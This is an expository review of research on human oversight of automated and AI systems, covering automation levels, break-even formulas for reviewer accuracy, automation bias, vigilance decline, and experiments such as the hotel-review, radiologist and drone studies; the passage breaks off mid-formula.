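# How human oversight affects the performance of mixed human-machine teams

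## What oversight means and how its effect on a team is measured

Human oversight means that a person approves, monitors, stops or replaces a machine's decisions. Pilots, radiologists, drone operators and users of AI software all do this in some form, and many laws and company rules require it. The usual reason is that a person will catch the machine's errors before they take effect. But people take time, lose attention and make mistakes, so a machine can do worse with a reviewer than without one. Whether it does depends on which outcome researchers measure and what they compare the team with.

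A small drone experiment illustrates most of the problem of defining and measuring oversight. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, had 24 US Air Force Academy cadets supervise simulated drones, three in one eight-minute trial and five in another. The drones flew themselves, but the computer occasionally proposed a new route for one of them, which the cadet had to accept or reject. Cadets were told to accept a route unless it ran through a threat zone or crossed another drone's path. They also had four other jobs: identifying unknown aircraft, finding enemy tanks in photographs, answering a warning light within ten seconds, and counting symbols on the map.

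Human-factors researchers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors machines that carry out the detailed work. The cadet oversees route changes through approval before action, which means no drone turns until a person consents.

### From manual work to full automation

The cadet could have a larger or smaller part in the same route change. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of human involvement for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and later researchers have used it widely in other fields. Five arrangements cover the scale's range.

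| Arrangement | What happens to a new route | Level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | The person plots it without help | 1 |
| Advice | The computer lists routes, narrows the list or recommends one; the person enters the choice | 2 to 4 |
| Approval before action | The computer carries out its own proposal once the person consents | 5 |
| Veto | The computer carries out its proposal unless the person stops it within a set time | 6 |
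| Full automation | The computer changes the route at once and may or may not inform the person | 7 to 10 |

Older studies call approval before action "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". Policy texts prefer "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The practical difference is that when the person does nothing, the machine waits under approval but acts under veto. For example, an operator who is busy with a photograph delays the drone's turn under approval, but lets it turn unchecked under veto.

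Override means that a person replaces the machine's decision with a different one, and it can occur at several levels. A cadet overrides the computer by rejecting its proposed route and plotting another, and an operator overrides a drone by calling it back after it has turned. A veto alone stops the new route without supplying a better one, and the old route may lead into danger.

A level of automation usually describes one function of a system rather than the whole system. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had each operator supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Flight control was automatic for every operator, but the help with scheduling and weapons varied. One group worked from a text table, another from a coloured timeline, and a third from a timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions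 for which deadline to move. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons whenever the rules of engagement allowed, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to stop it. Cummings and Mitchell place these versions at roughly levels 1, 2, 4 and 6.

Studies can use the same label for different tasks. Cummings and Mitchell treat their version with suggestions as the nearest match to management by consent in earlier work, although its suggestions concerned the operator's workload and the operator still fired the weapons by hand. That version did worst of the four when plans changed often. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that in an experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues, management by consent had clear advantages over both manual control and management by exception. Because the tasks differed, the two results don't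 necessarily contradict each other.

Operators may also ignore the arrangement the designers gave them. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a follow-up study by Ruff's group that found no difference in performance between consent and exception. People with a veto consistently saw what the computer was about to do and did it themselves before the time ran out. They were nominally working at level 6, but acting on the computer's advice by hand is closer to level 4.

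Such cases add to an old dispute about whether the scale is useful. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports the criticism that such schemes lack a scientific basis, fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that levels can change from moment to moment, and that without them people cannot say what "semi-autonomous" means or compare one design with another. The scale works well as a vocabulary for reading the evidence, but a system's level is a poor predictor of how well the team will perform.

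### Three baselines

A claim that oversight helps needs a baseline. Measuring its effect takes three results on the same task: those of the person alone (P), the machine alone (M), and the team (T). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these results to define two kinds of success. Augmentation means that the team beats the person alone (T > P). Synergy means that the team beats both the person alone and the machine alone (T > P and T > M).

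An experiment in which people had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones illustrates the gap. Out of 100 reviews, people alone judged 55 correctly, an AI system alone 73, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69. P shows a gain of 14 over people alone, which by itself suggests that the combination works, but M shows a loss of 4 compared with the AI alone. Both results are correct, because the predictions helped people a good deal, but people overturned more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones. The AI would therefore have done better with nobody reviewing its predictions.

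The same experimenters also had people classify pictures of birds, using the same design and an AI that was again 73 percent accurate. People alone reached 81 percent, higher than in the hotel review task, and the team reached 90 percent, which is both augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The hotel review result is more typical, since teams in the 106 experiments they pooled achieved augmentation but not synergy on average.

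The right baseline depends on the available alternatives. If the law forbids a hospital to let software diagnose by itself, the machine-alone result is not a relevant baseline, and it makes sense to test for augmentation, meaning whether the team does better than the unaided person. If the software could lawfully and safely run alone, comparing the team only with the unaided person makes the team look better than it should. Some tasks have neither baseline because neither a person nor a machine can do them alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude these.

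### The effect of a requirement

A rule that demands review raises a further question, which none of the three baselines answers by itself. The effect of the rule is the team's result with the duty to review minus the result of the same people and the same machine without that duty:

effect of the requirement = T (with the duty) − T (without the duty)

The second term depends on what people would do without the rule. If the hotel site would let the AI decide everything, the second term is 73, and the rule leads to 4 fewer correct decisions in every 100. If the site would not trust an AI without a person checking it and would keep using people alone, the rule makes the combination possible and adds 14 correct decisions in every 100. If the staff would check only the reviews about which the AI was least certain, and reached, say, 76 that way, a duty to check everything would lead to 7 fewer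 correct decisions in every 100, even though the team under the rule still beat the unaided person by 14.

Few studies directly measure how the duty to review a machine's decisions affects a team's performance. Nelson and colleagues required approval of every route change in every trial, so their comparison of three drones with five shows the effect of giving the reviewer more work, but not the effect of requiring review. Cummings and Mitchell come closer because they compared four arrangements, but none of the four let the computer fire without an operator who could stop it. A direct test would keep the people, the machine and the display the same and randomly assign the duty to review.

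### What studies count

Researchers mostly measure five outcomes: accuracy, time, volume of work, workload and rare serious errors. They can move in different directions within a single experiment, as they did for the cadets.

| Measure in the cadet experiment | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Warning-light tasks completed | 91% | 71% |
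| Average time to answer a proposed route | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Average time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Workload as the cadets rated it | 4.2 | 7.0 |

In Nelson and colleagues' study, cadets given two more drones kept up their performance on the tank task, but doing so made their performance worse elsewhere. If the study had reported only the tank results, the extra drones would have appeared to do no harm.

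A team's accuracy depends on both the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that they stop, and their false override rate, which is the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. A single accuracy percentage for the team doesn't show either rate.

The most predictable effect of review is delay, and a more capable machine does not always reduce it. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a simulation in which people took longer over drone routes when automation was high, because they were checking an aid they knew to be imperfect. The machine's total wait is longer than the time the person spends working on its problem. Mitchell and colleagues divide the wait into the time the operator spends on the vehicle's problem, the time the vehicle queues behind another, and the time before the operator notices that it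 needs help. In their four-drone experiment, the time before the operator noticed made up most of the wait, and timing only the operator's decisions would have missed it.

The time each review takes limits how many decisions a team can make. If a reviewer spends six seconds on each decision, the team can make at most ten a minute, however fast the machine is. Researchers measure workload by asking people to rate it, or by adding a side task, such as watching for a warning light, and seeing how much attention people have left for it. People tend to perform best under a moderate workload, so a lower one is not always better.

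Rare serious errors are the most common reason for requiring human review, and they are the hardest outcome to measure. In the four-drone experiment, the higher command sometimes removed a target from the list by text message, and an operator who missed the change could wrongly let a drone destroy a friendly target. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the veto version did best on several measures but had more of these errors.

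Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, three for each version, and counted eight wrongly destroyed targets in all, seven of them when plans changed often. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion about the versions, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell interpreted the errors under veto as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. But the operators with the plain text table, who fired every weapon by hand, also destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups with intermediate automation, and automation bias cannot explain that. The veto group was not badly informed either, since it did somewhat better than the others on questions about what was currently happening.

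Most experiments are too small to detect rarer errors reliably. If a team lets through one disastrous decision in 1,000, a trial with 300 decisions has a 74 percent chance of containing none. Averages from normal operation can also mislead, because they leave out how the team performs when something fails. The National Academies cite a pattern that researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results while everything works but worsens them when something fails, because the person has come to depend on it.

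### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers all five outcomes. Mathematical models show when a reviewer must help or harm, under assumptions that need checking. Experiments on single decisions suit accuracy best, because the researchers know the right answer and can obtain all three baselines. Simulations with several vehicles add competing tasks and time pressure, but usually have few participants and controlled conditions. Nelson and colleagues tested their cadets in a quiet room with no breakdowns, and suspected that one malfunction might cut the workable number of drones to two or three. Trials with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in a series of actions, show how people handle a long run of permission requests.

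Field studies examine trained staff whose decisions have real consequences, but they often lack a measure of how the machine would have performed alone. Jamieson and Skraaning call for more of this realistic research because, they argue, models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Accident records are the main source on disasters. They can show how oversight fails but not how often, because they seldom include cases where a person stepped in and no accident followed.

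## What theory predicts about when a reviewer helps

A reviewer raises a team's accuracy only if they correct more answers than they spoil. Whether they do depends on how often the machine is right (p), the reviewer's catch rate (c) and their false override rate (f). The arithmetic is simplest when a task has two possible answers, such as match or no match, because rejecting the wrong answer then leaves only the right one.

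### The break-even accuracy

The team's correct answers consist of the machine's right answers that the reviewer leaves alone and the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects:

team accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Subtracting the machine's own accuracy, p, gives the effect of review, (1 − p)c − pf. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − p)c > pf, or equivalently p < c / (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches a fraction c of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns a fraction f of its right answers. The break-even accuracy is then c / (c + f), and if the machine is more accurate than that, the reviewer makes the result worse. For example, if a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overturns 4 percent of its right answers (f = 0.04), the break-even accuracy is about 93 percent.

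| Out of 1,000 cases | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 100 | 30 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 50 | 15 |
| Right answers the reviewer overturns | 36 | about 39 |
| Correct answers after review | 914 | about 946 |
| Effect of review | +14 | about −24 |

The break-even accuracy is 0.5 / 0.54, or about 92.6 percent. The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but the better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly overturn. The break-even depends only on the ratio of f to c, so halving the false override rate or doubling the catch rate would raise it to the same level, about 96.2 percent. Even a reviewer who caught every error would therefore make the 97 percent machine's final answers less accurate if they also overturned 4 percent of its right answers.

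The condition also lets us partly infer how reviewers behaved in experiments that report only totals. In the hotel review experiment, the AI alone scored 73 percent and the team scored 69, so people's false override rate must have been more than 37 percent of their catch rate. The condition is harder to meet in tasks with more than two possible answers, because c then counts only the errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer.

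### The costs of errors and delay

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some are often much more harmful than others. Suppose a machine approves payments, and letting a fraudulent one through costs ten times as much as needlessly stopping a genuine one. Without review, the 30 errors of the 97 percent machine cost 300 units per 1,000 cases. With review, 15 missed errors cost 150 and about 39 needless overrides cost 39, for a total of 189. Review now reduces the total cost, although it still lowers accuracy. If a missed error costs K times as much as a needless override, the break-even accuracy becomes Kc / (Kc + f), which is about 99.2 percent when K is 10.

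Delay adds a cost, d, to every case, including all those in which the machine was right. Review then pays only if

(1 − p)cK − pf > d

For the 97 percent machine, the left side is about 0.11, so the loss from each check must be less than about a ninth of the loss from a needless override. For a 99 percent machine, it must be less than about a hundredth.

Human-factors researchers have long used this kind of calculation. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a rule for choosing between a person and an automatic detector, based on each one's misses and false alarms, the harm each mistake does and the probability of a failure. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a similar formula for fraud checks. Compared with having people review everything, automation saves the cost of each skipped review and blocks some fraud that a reviewer would have missed.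 But it also lets through some fraud that a reviewer would have stopped, and it harms genuine customers by blocking them. Setting the gains equal to the losses gives the review cost at which automation and full review are equally good.

### Automation bias

These formulas treat c and f as constants, but both change with the machine, the task and the time on duty. Skitka measured one reason for this in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Her team had 80 students steer a simple simulated aircraft while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half the students had an aid that told them when to respond. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

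Students with the aid showed both forms of automation bias. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which the aid was silent, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, about 65 percent, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

The aid was still useful overall. Students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A system acting on the aid's prompts alone would have scored 88, so the students improved on the aid by less than one event. These averages imply a catch rate of about 0.47, a false override rate of about 0.056 (including events that students missed despite a correct prompt) and a break-even accuracy of about 89 percent, just above the aid's 88 percent. If students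 with the aid had noticed its silent failures as often as students without it noticed the same events, the catch rate would have been about 0.66 and the break-even accuracy about 92 percent.

Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough. Adding a second person may not help much. When Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind.

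### Fatigue and rare errors

Attention also declines with time. In the Second World War, British radar observers on aircraft missed more submarines the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later studies found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. The same problem could affect someone who approves an AI agent's actions for hours.

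In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research and finds that researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling signals from noise, demand stronger evidence before responding, or stop looking for a while.

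If a reviewer lets half of the cases through unread, c and f both fall by half, so the break-even stays the same and review has half the effect. The gain with the 90 percent machine falls from 14 correct answers to 7, and the loss with the 97 percent machine from 24 to 12. A tired reviewer who reads every case but judges it less well is worse than one who skips cases, because they catch fewer errors without making fewer needless overrides.

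People are more likely to be inattentive when they monitor a reliable machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system had missed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the system's reliability. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) reports two experiments in which people kept getting worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience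 with them.

Rarity itself also lowers the catch rate, an effect psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game found 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

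*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but do not reliably become worse at telling targets from other things. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect may be too large, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and because feedback after every trial, which many workplaces lack, increased the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and offers a different explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

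Demanding more evidence before overriding lowers both c and f, which can raise accuracy. Suppose the reviewer in the example becomes more reluctant to override but can tell right answers from wrong ones just as well. In the standard model of signal detection, raising their threshold by half a standard deviation lowers the catch rate from 50 to 31 percent and the false override rate from 4 to 1.2 percent. With the 97 percent machine, the team then gets about 967 answers right instead of 946. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the total harm rises from 189 units to about 219. The low-prevalence effect is therefore most harmful where errors are rare and serious, which is where people most want a reviewer.

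### Anchoring and loss of skill

Most reviewers see the machine's answer before they have formed their own, and people tend to stay close to a figure or judgment they have already seen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that this anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision. In an experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity, because people anchored on the score. A reviewer who anchors on the machine's answer also tends to repeat its mistakes, so they are less useful as a second opinion.

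Skill declines more slowly than attention. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more advanced the automation, the more the system depends on a person when something goes wrong, but the less practice that person has had in doing the work by hand. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) makes a related prediction, that people may learn less from a more reliable assistant because they can copy its answers. People who judge well only with the assistant present would then be the least able to tell when it is wrong. Both arguments describe mechanisms, and neither estimates how far a reviewer's catch rate falls.

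### Endsley's argument

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley combined several of these effects into what she calls the automation conundrum. In a passage that the National Academies quote, she argues that as designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is going on and less able to take over. People have little reason to watch a reliable machine, so they turn to other work, which the automation was often meant to free them to do. When the machine fails, they must first work out what has happened, possibly with skills they have not used for months. The problem gets worse when one person supervises many machines.

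In the formula, this means c falls as p rises. A better machine can still leave fewer errors overall. If a machine is right 90 percent of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, 50 errors remain in 1,000 cases. If a machine that is right 99 percent of the time made the same reviewer so inattentive that they caught only a tenth of its errors, 9 would remain. Endsley's argument applies most strongly to designers who make a machine more autonomous and count on a person as a backup, since they may assume the person will catch errors at the rate measured when the machine failed often.

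More accurate machines can still cause more harm if people use them much more. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), developers' use of AI triples the number of applications an agency receives, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

The National Academies report that intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but generally not well enough to solve the problem. Periods of manual work help people stay engaged and keep their skills, but the team must give up the automation during those periods.

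### What a person can add

To help, even an attentive and skilled reviewer needs something that the machine lacks, often information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives the examples of a driver who can deal with an unusual street layout around construction work and a hiring manager who notices things about an applicant that are not on the CV.

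A reviewer with no extra information can also help if they make different mistakes from the machine. Suppose a person and a machine are each right 90 percent of the time on a task with two answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases, so a team that always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right 99 percent of the time. If they fail on the same cases, the team cannot do better than 90 percent by choosing between their answers.

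Besides making different errors from the machine, the reviewer must know when to trust their own answer. If the reviewer always imposes their own judgment, the team is only as accurate as the reviewer, so the review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine. To reach the best possible result of 99 percent, the reviewer must override the machine in the right cases and accept its answer in the others.

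How often a reviewer and a machine make the same errors can depend on the machine and its settings. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), about 200 people per algorithm judged pairs of faces selected by four commercial face recognition algorithms. People recognised true matches about equally well for all four. But at the setting that allowed more false matches, they accepted far more of one algorithm's false matches than of the others'. An agency that changes its software or settings could therefore lose part of the benefit of review, even if its staff stay the same.

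### Who should have the final decision

Athey and colleagues ask when an employer should give the final decision to a worker and when to an AI, given that the worker chooses how hard to try. In their model, the employer's ideal option is worth B to the employer. The worker prefers another option, worth only αB to the employer, where α is between 0 and 1. When α is near 1, their interests nearly coincide. The worker learns what the options are worth with probability e, which represents effort and has a cost. The AI learns this with probability E at no extra cost, and if it does, it picks the employer's ideal option.

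If the worker decides, the AI's answer is used only when the worker has found nothing. If the AI decides, the worker's answer counts only when the AI has found nothing. The employer's expected payoffs are:

- worker decides: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- AI decides: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Workers try harder when they have the final decision than when the AI has it, because their findings then matter in every case and not only in the cases the AI leaves undecided. In both arrangements they try less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel".

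The next table applies these equations to a case where α is 0.9, B is 1, the worker gets half as much from the employer's ideal option as from their own favourite, and the cost of effort rises with its square.

| How often the AI finds the best option | Effort if the worker decides | Effort if the AI decides | Employer's payoff if the worker decides | Employer's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
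| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 53% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The mediocre AI leaves the employer worse off than having no AI, because the employer loses more from the worker's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. The employer should let the worker decide if it has the mediocre AI, and let the AI decide if it has the very good one. If the worker's effort responded less to the AI's quality, a better AI would always benefit the employer. When effort responds strongly, Athey and colleagues find that an employer may do best with an AI that is deliberately less reliable, or one biased towards options the worker dislikes, because this gives the worker a reason to stay alert.

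The model leaves out much of what makes oversight difficult. In the basic version, the AI gives no answer when it has not found the best option, so the worker never has to spot a wrong answer that looks right. If the AI could be wrong without warning, the worker's lost effort would do more harm than in the table.

Some experimental evidence supports the prediction about effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who assessed résumés with AI systems of different quality. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, stayed more alert and got better at the task.

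Paying reviewers for accuracy can counteract this, but it becomes expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Suppose checking a decision takes effort that a reviewer values at 10 cents, the reviewer catches half of all errors and makes no needless overrides, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct final decision. With a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $2 to make checking worthwhile. With a 99 percent machine, the increase is half a percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $20. The employer pays it in nearly every case, mostly for answers that the machine got right alone. Bastani and Cachon's work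 supports using machines whose weak points people can predict, because reviewers can then concentrate on the decisions most likely to be wrong.

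## Experiments in which people review single decisions

In the most common kind of oversight experiment, a person sees a case, such as an X-ray or a hotel review, and a machine's answer, and then gives the final answer. On average, people with a machine do better than people alone, but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever is better.

### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported results for people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers describe 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons, because many of the experiments tested several versions of a system or measured several outcomes.

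To combine measures as different as accuracy and quality, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average), with a correction for small samples. For example, if the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points below the baseline.

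| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and machine | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

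The first row measures augmentation and the second measures synergy. The average loss in the second row is small, but it surprised the researchers. "Many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better," Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The second row's baseline is demanding because it is whichever scored higher in that experiment, the human alone or the machine alone, and a manager would not always know in advance which that would be.

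The third and fourth rows separate deciding (choosing from a fixed set of options) from creating (producing open-ended content such as text or images). Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes a lot of routine work, which the AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Approving or vetoing a machine's proposal is a decision of this kind, so the loss of 0.27 is more relevant to oversight.

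The averages cover very different results. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 percent of the variation between comparisons reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. Whether the AI explained its answers or stated how confident it was accounted for little of this variation, and teams did not do significantly better with either of these popular remedies.

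Journals may also prefer positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this bias in the comparisons with people alone, so the true gain may be smaller than 0.64. They found none in the comparisons with the better partner.

### Hotel reviews and birds

The largest difference in the table is between experiments where the person alone did better than the machine alone and those where the machine did better. A study by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong includes an example of each, the bird pictures and the fake hotel reviews.

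On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI alone scored 73 percent, and the team scored 69 percent. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78 percent of the reviews and their own judgment on the rest would also average 69 percent, so the result is no evidence that people knew when to trust the AI over themselves.

In the bird experiment, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone scored 73 percent, and the team scored 90 percent. Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's would have given a score between 73 and 81 percent, so it can't explain the team's result. The AI made 27 errors in every 100 pictures, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them, or 63 percent, for the team to reach 90. If the person and the AI had made their errors independently, both would have been wrong on about 5 pictures in 100, so a team that always chose the correct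 answer when either had it would have scored about 95 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the machine. A simpler possibility is that people who score 55 percent when there are only two possible answers, barely better than a coin toss, have little knowledge to add, however well they judge the AI. Under either explanation, a reviewer is most likely to reduce accuracy when the machine does better than an organisation's staff, which tends to be why the organisation adopted it.

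### What the meta-analysis leaves open

The meta-analysis does not directly measure the effect of requiring review. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They recorded features such as the type of task, AI and participant, but not whether people had to check each answer. Few of the experiments compare required review with no requirement, so the loss of 0.23 is the effect of requiring review only if an organisation would otherwise have used the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better.

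Most of the experiments also score every mistake equally, so a drop in average accuracy doesn't rule out a benefit from preventing rare, very harmful errors. Vaccaro and colleagues say that in work such as radiology or bail decisions, including people may still be worthwhile if they prevent a few such errors.

### People who may change the machine's estimate

One experiment comes closer to testing a requirement, because it varied whether people could intervene at all. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict US high school students' percentile ranks in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each high school student, such as family background, favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college.

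Each participant made 20 predictions in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova had selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles, and told participants that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 people, the estimate counted as their prediction and they could not change it. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could change it as much as they liked.

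Letting people adjust the model's estimate made them more likely to choose the model over the human source, about 73 percent of the time compared with 66 percent. When they could adjust the estimate, they also rated their confidence in their final predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

However, people who could change the estimate made slightly worse predictions. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept it. The difference is only about 3 percent, but it is statistically significant. People who could change the estimates changed 63 percent of them, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw.

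The most worrying result for oversight is that people did not focus their changes on the worst estimates. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. People adjusted 60 percent of these estimates and 64 percent of the others. When they made a change, they moved the large errors by an average of 9.6 percentiles and the other estimates by 11.3.

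A likely reason is that participants had no information beyond what the model used. Both the person and the model would have misjudged a student who did much better or worse than the nine facts suggested. A teacher who knew the student might have noticed the error, and Sele and Chugunova accept that experts, or people with extra information, might do better. Participants also received no feedback during the experiment, so they could not discover that their changes were making things worse.

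Whether the extra use of the model is worth the lost accuracy depends on how good the alternative is. In this experiment, the human source was just as accurate as the model, so choosing the model more often brought no benefit. If the model were much more accurate than the alternative, letting people adjust its predictions would lead them to use the better source for only 7 more predictions in 100, while raising everyone's error by 0.6 percentiles. On these figures, the model's average error would have to be about 9 percentiles lower than the alternative's before the extra use made up for the harm.

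The experiment also did not require people who could change an estimate to read it before submitting it. Requiring them to check every estimate might have led to more careful corrections or to more unnecessary ones.

### Radiologists who see an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. In some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, in some the patient's history, and in some both. The history included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results, neither of which the AI had used.

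The largest group, 159 radiologists, assessed 15 patients under each of the four conditions. A second group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients under every condition, in four sessions at least two weeks apart, so they would be unlikely to remember the AI's earlier answers. The other 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The second and third designs show how a radiologist's opinion of a patient changes when the AI's prediction appears.

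Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared every answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. They measured overall accuracy by how well a radiologist or the AI ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own assessment scored 0.88, so the radiologists' assessments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

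Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. It also made the radiologists about 4 percent slower. Seeing the patient's history, however, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also benefited when they had been uncertain themselves, but the AI's prediction misled them when they had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

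Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form, it is:

log odds that the condition is present = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log odds)

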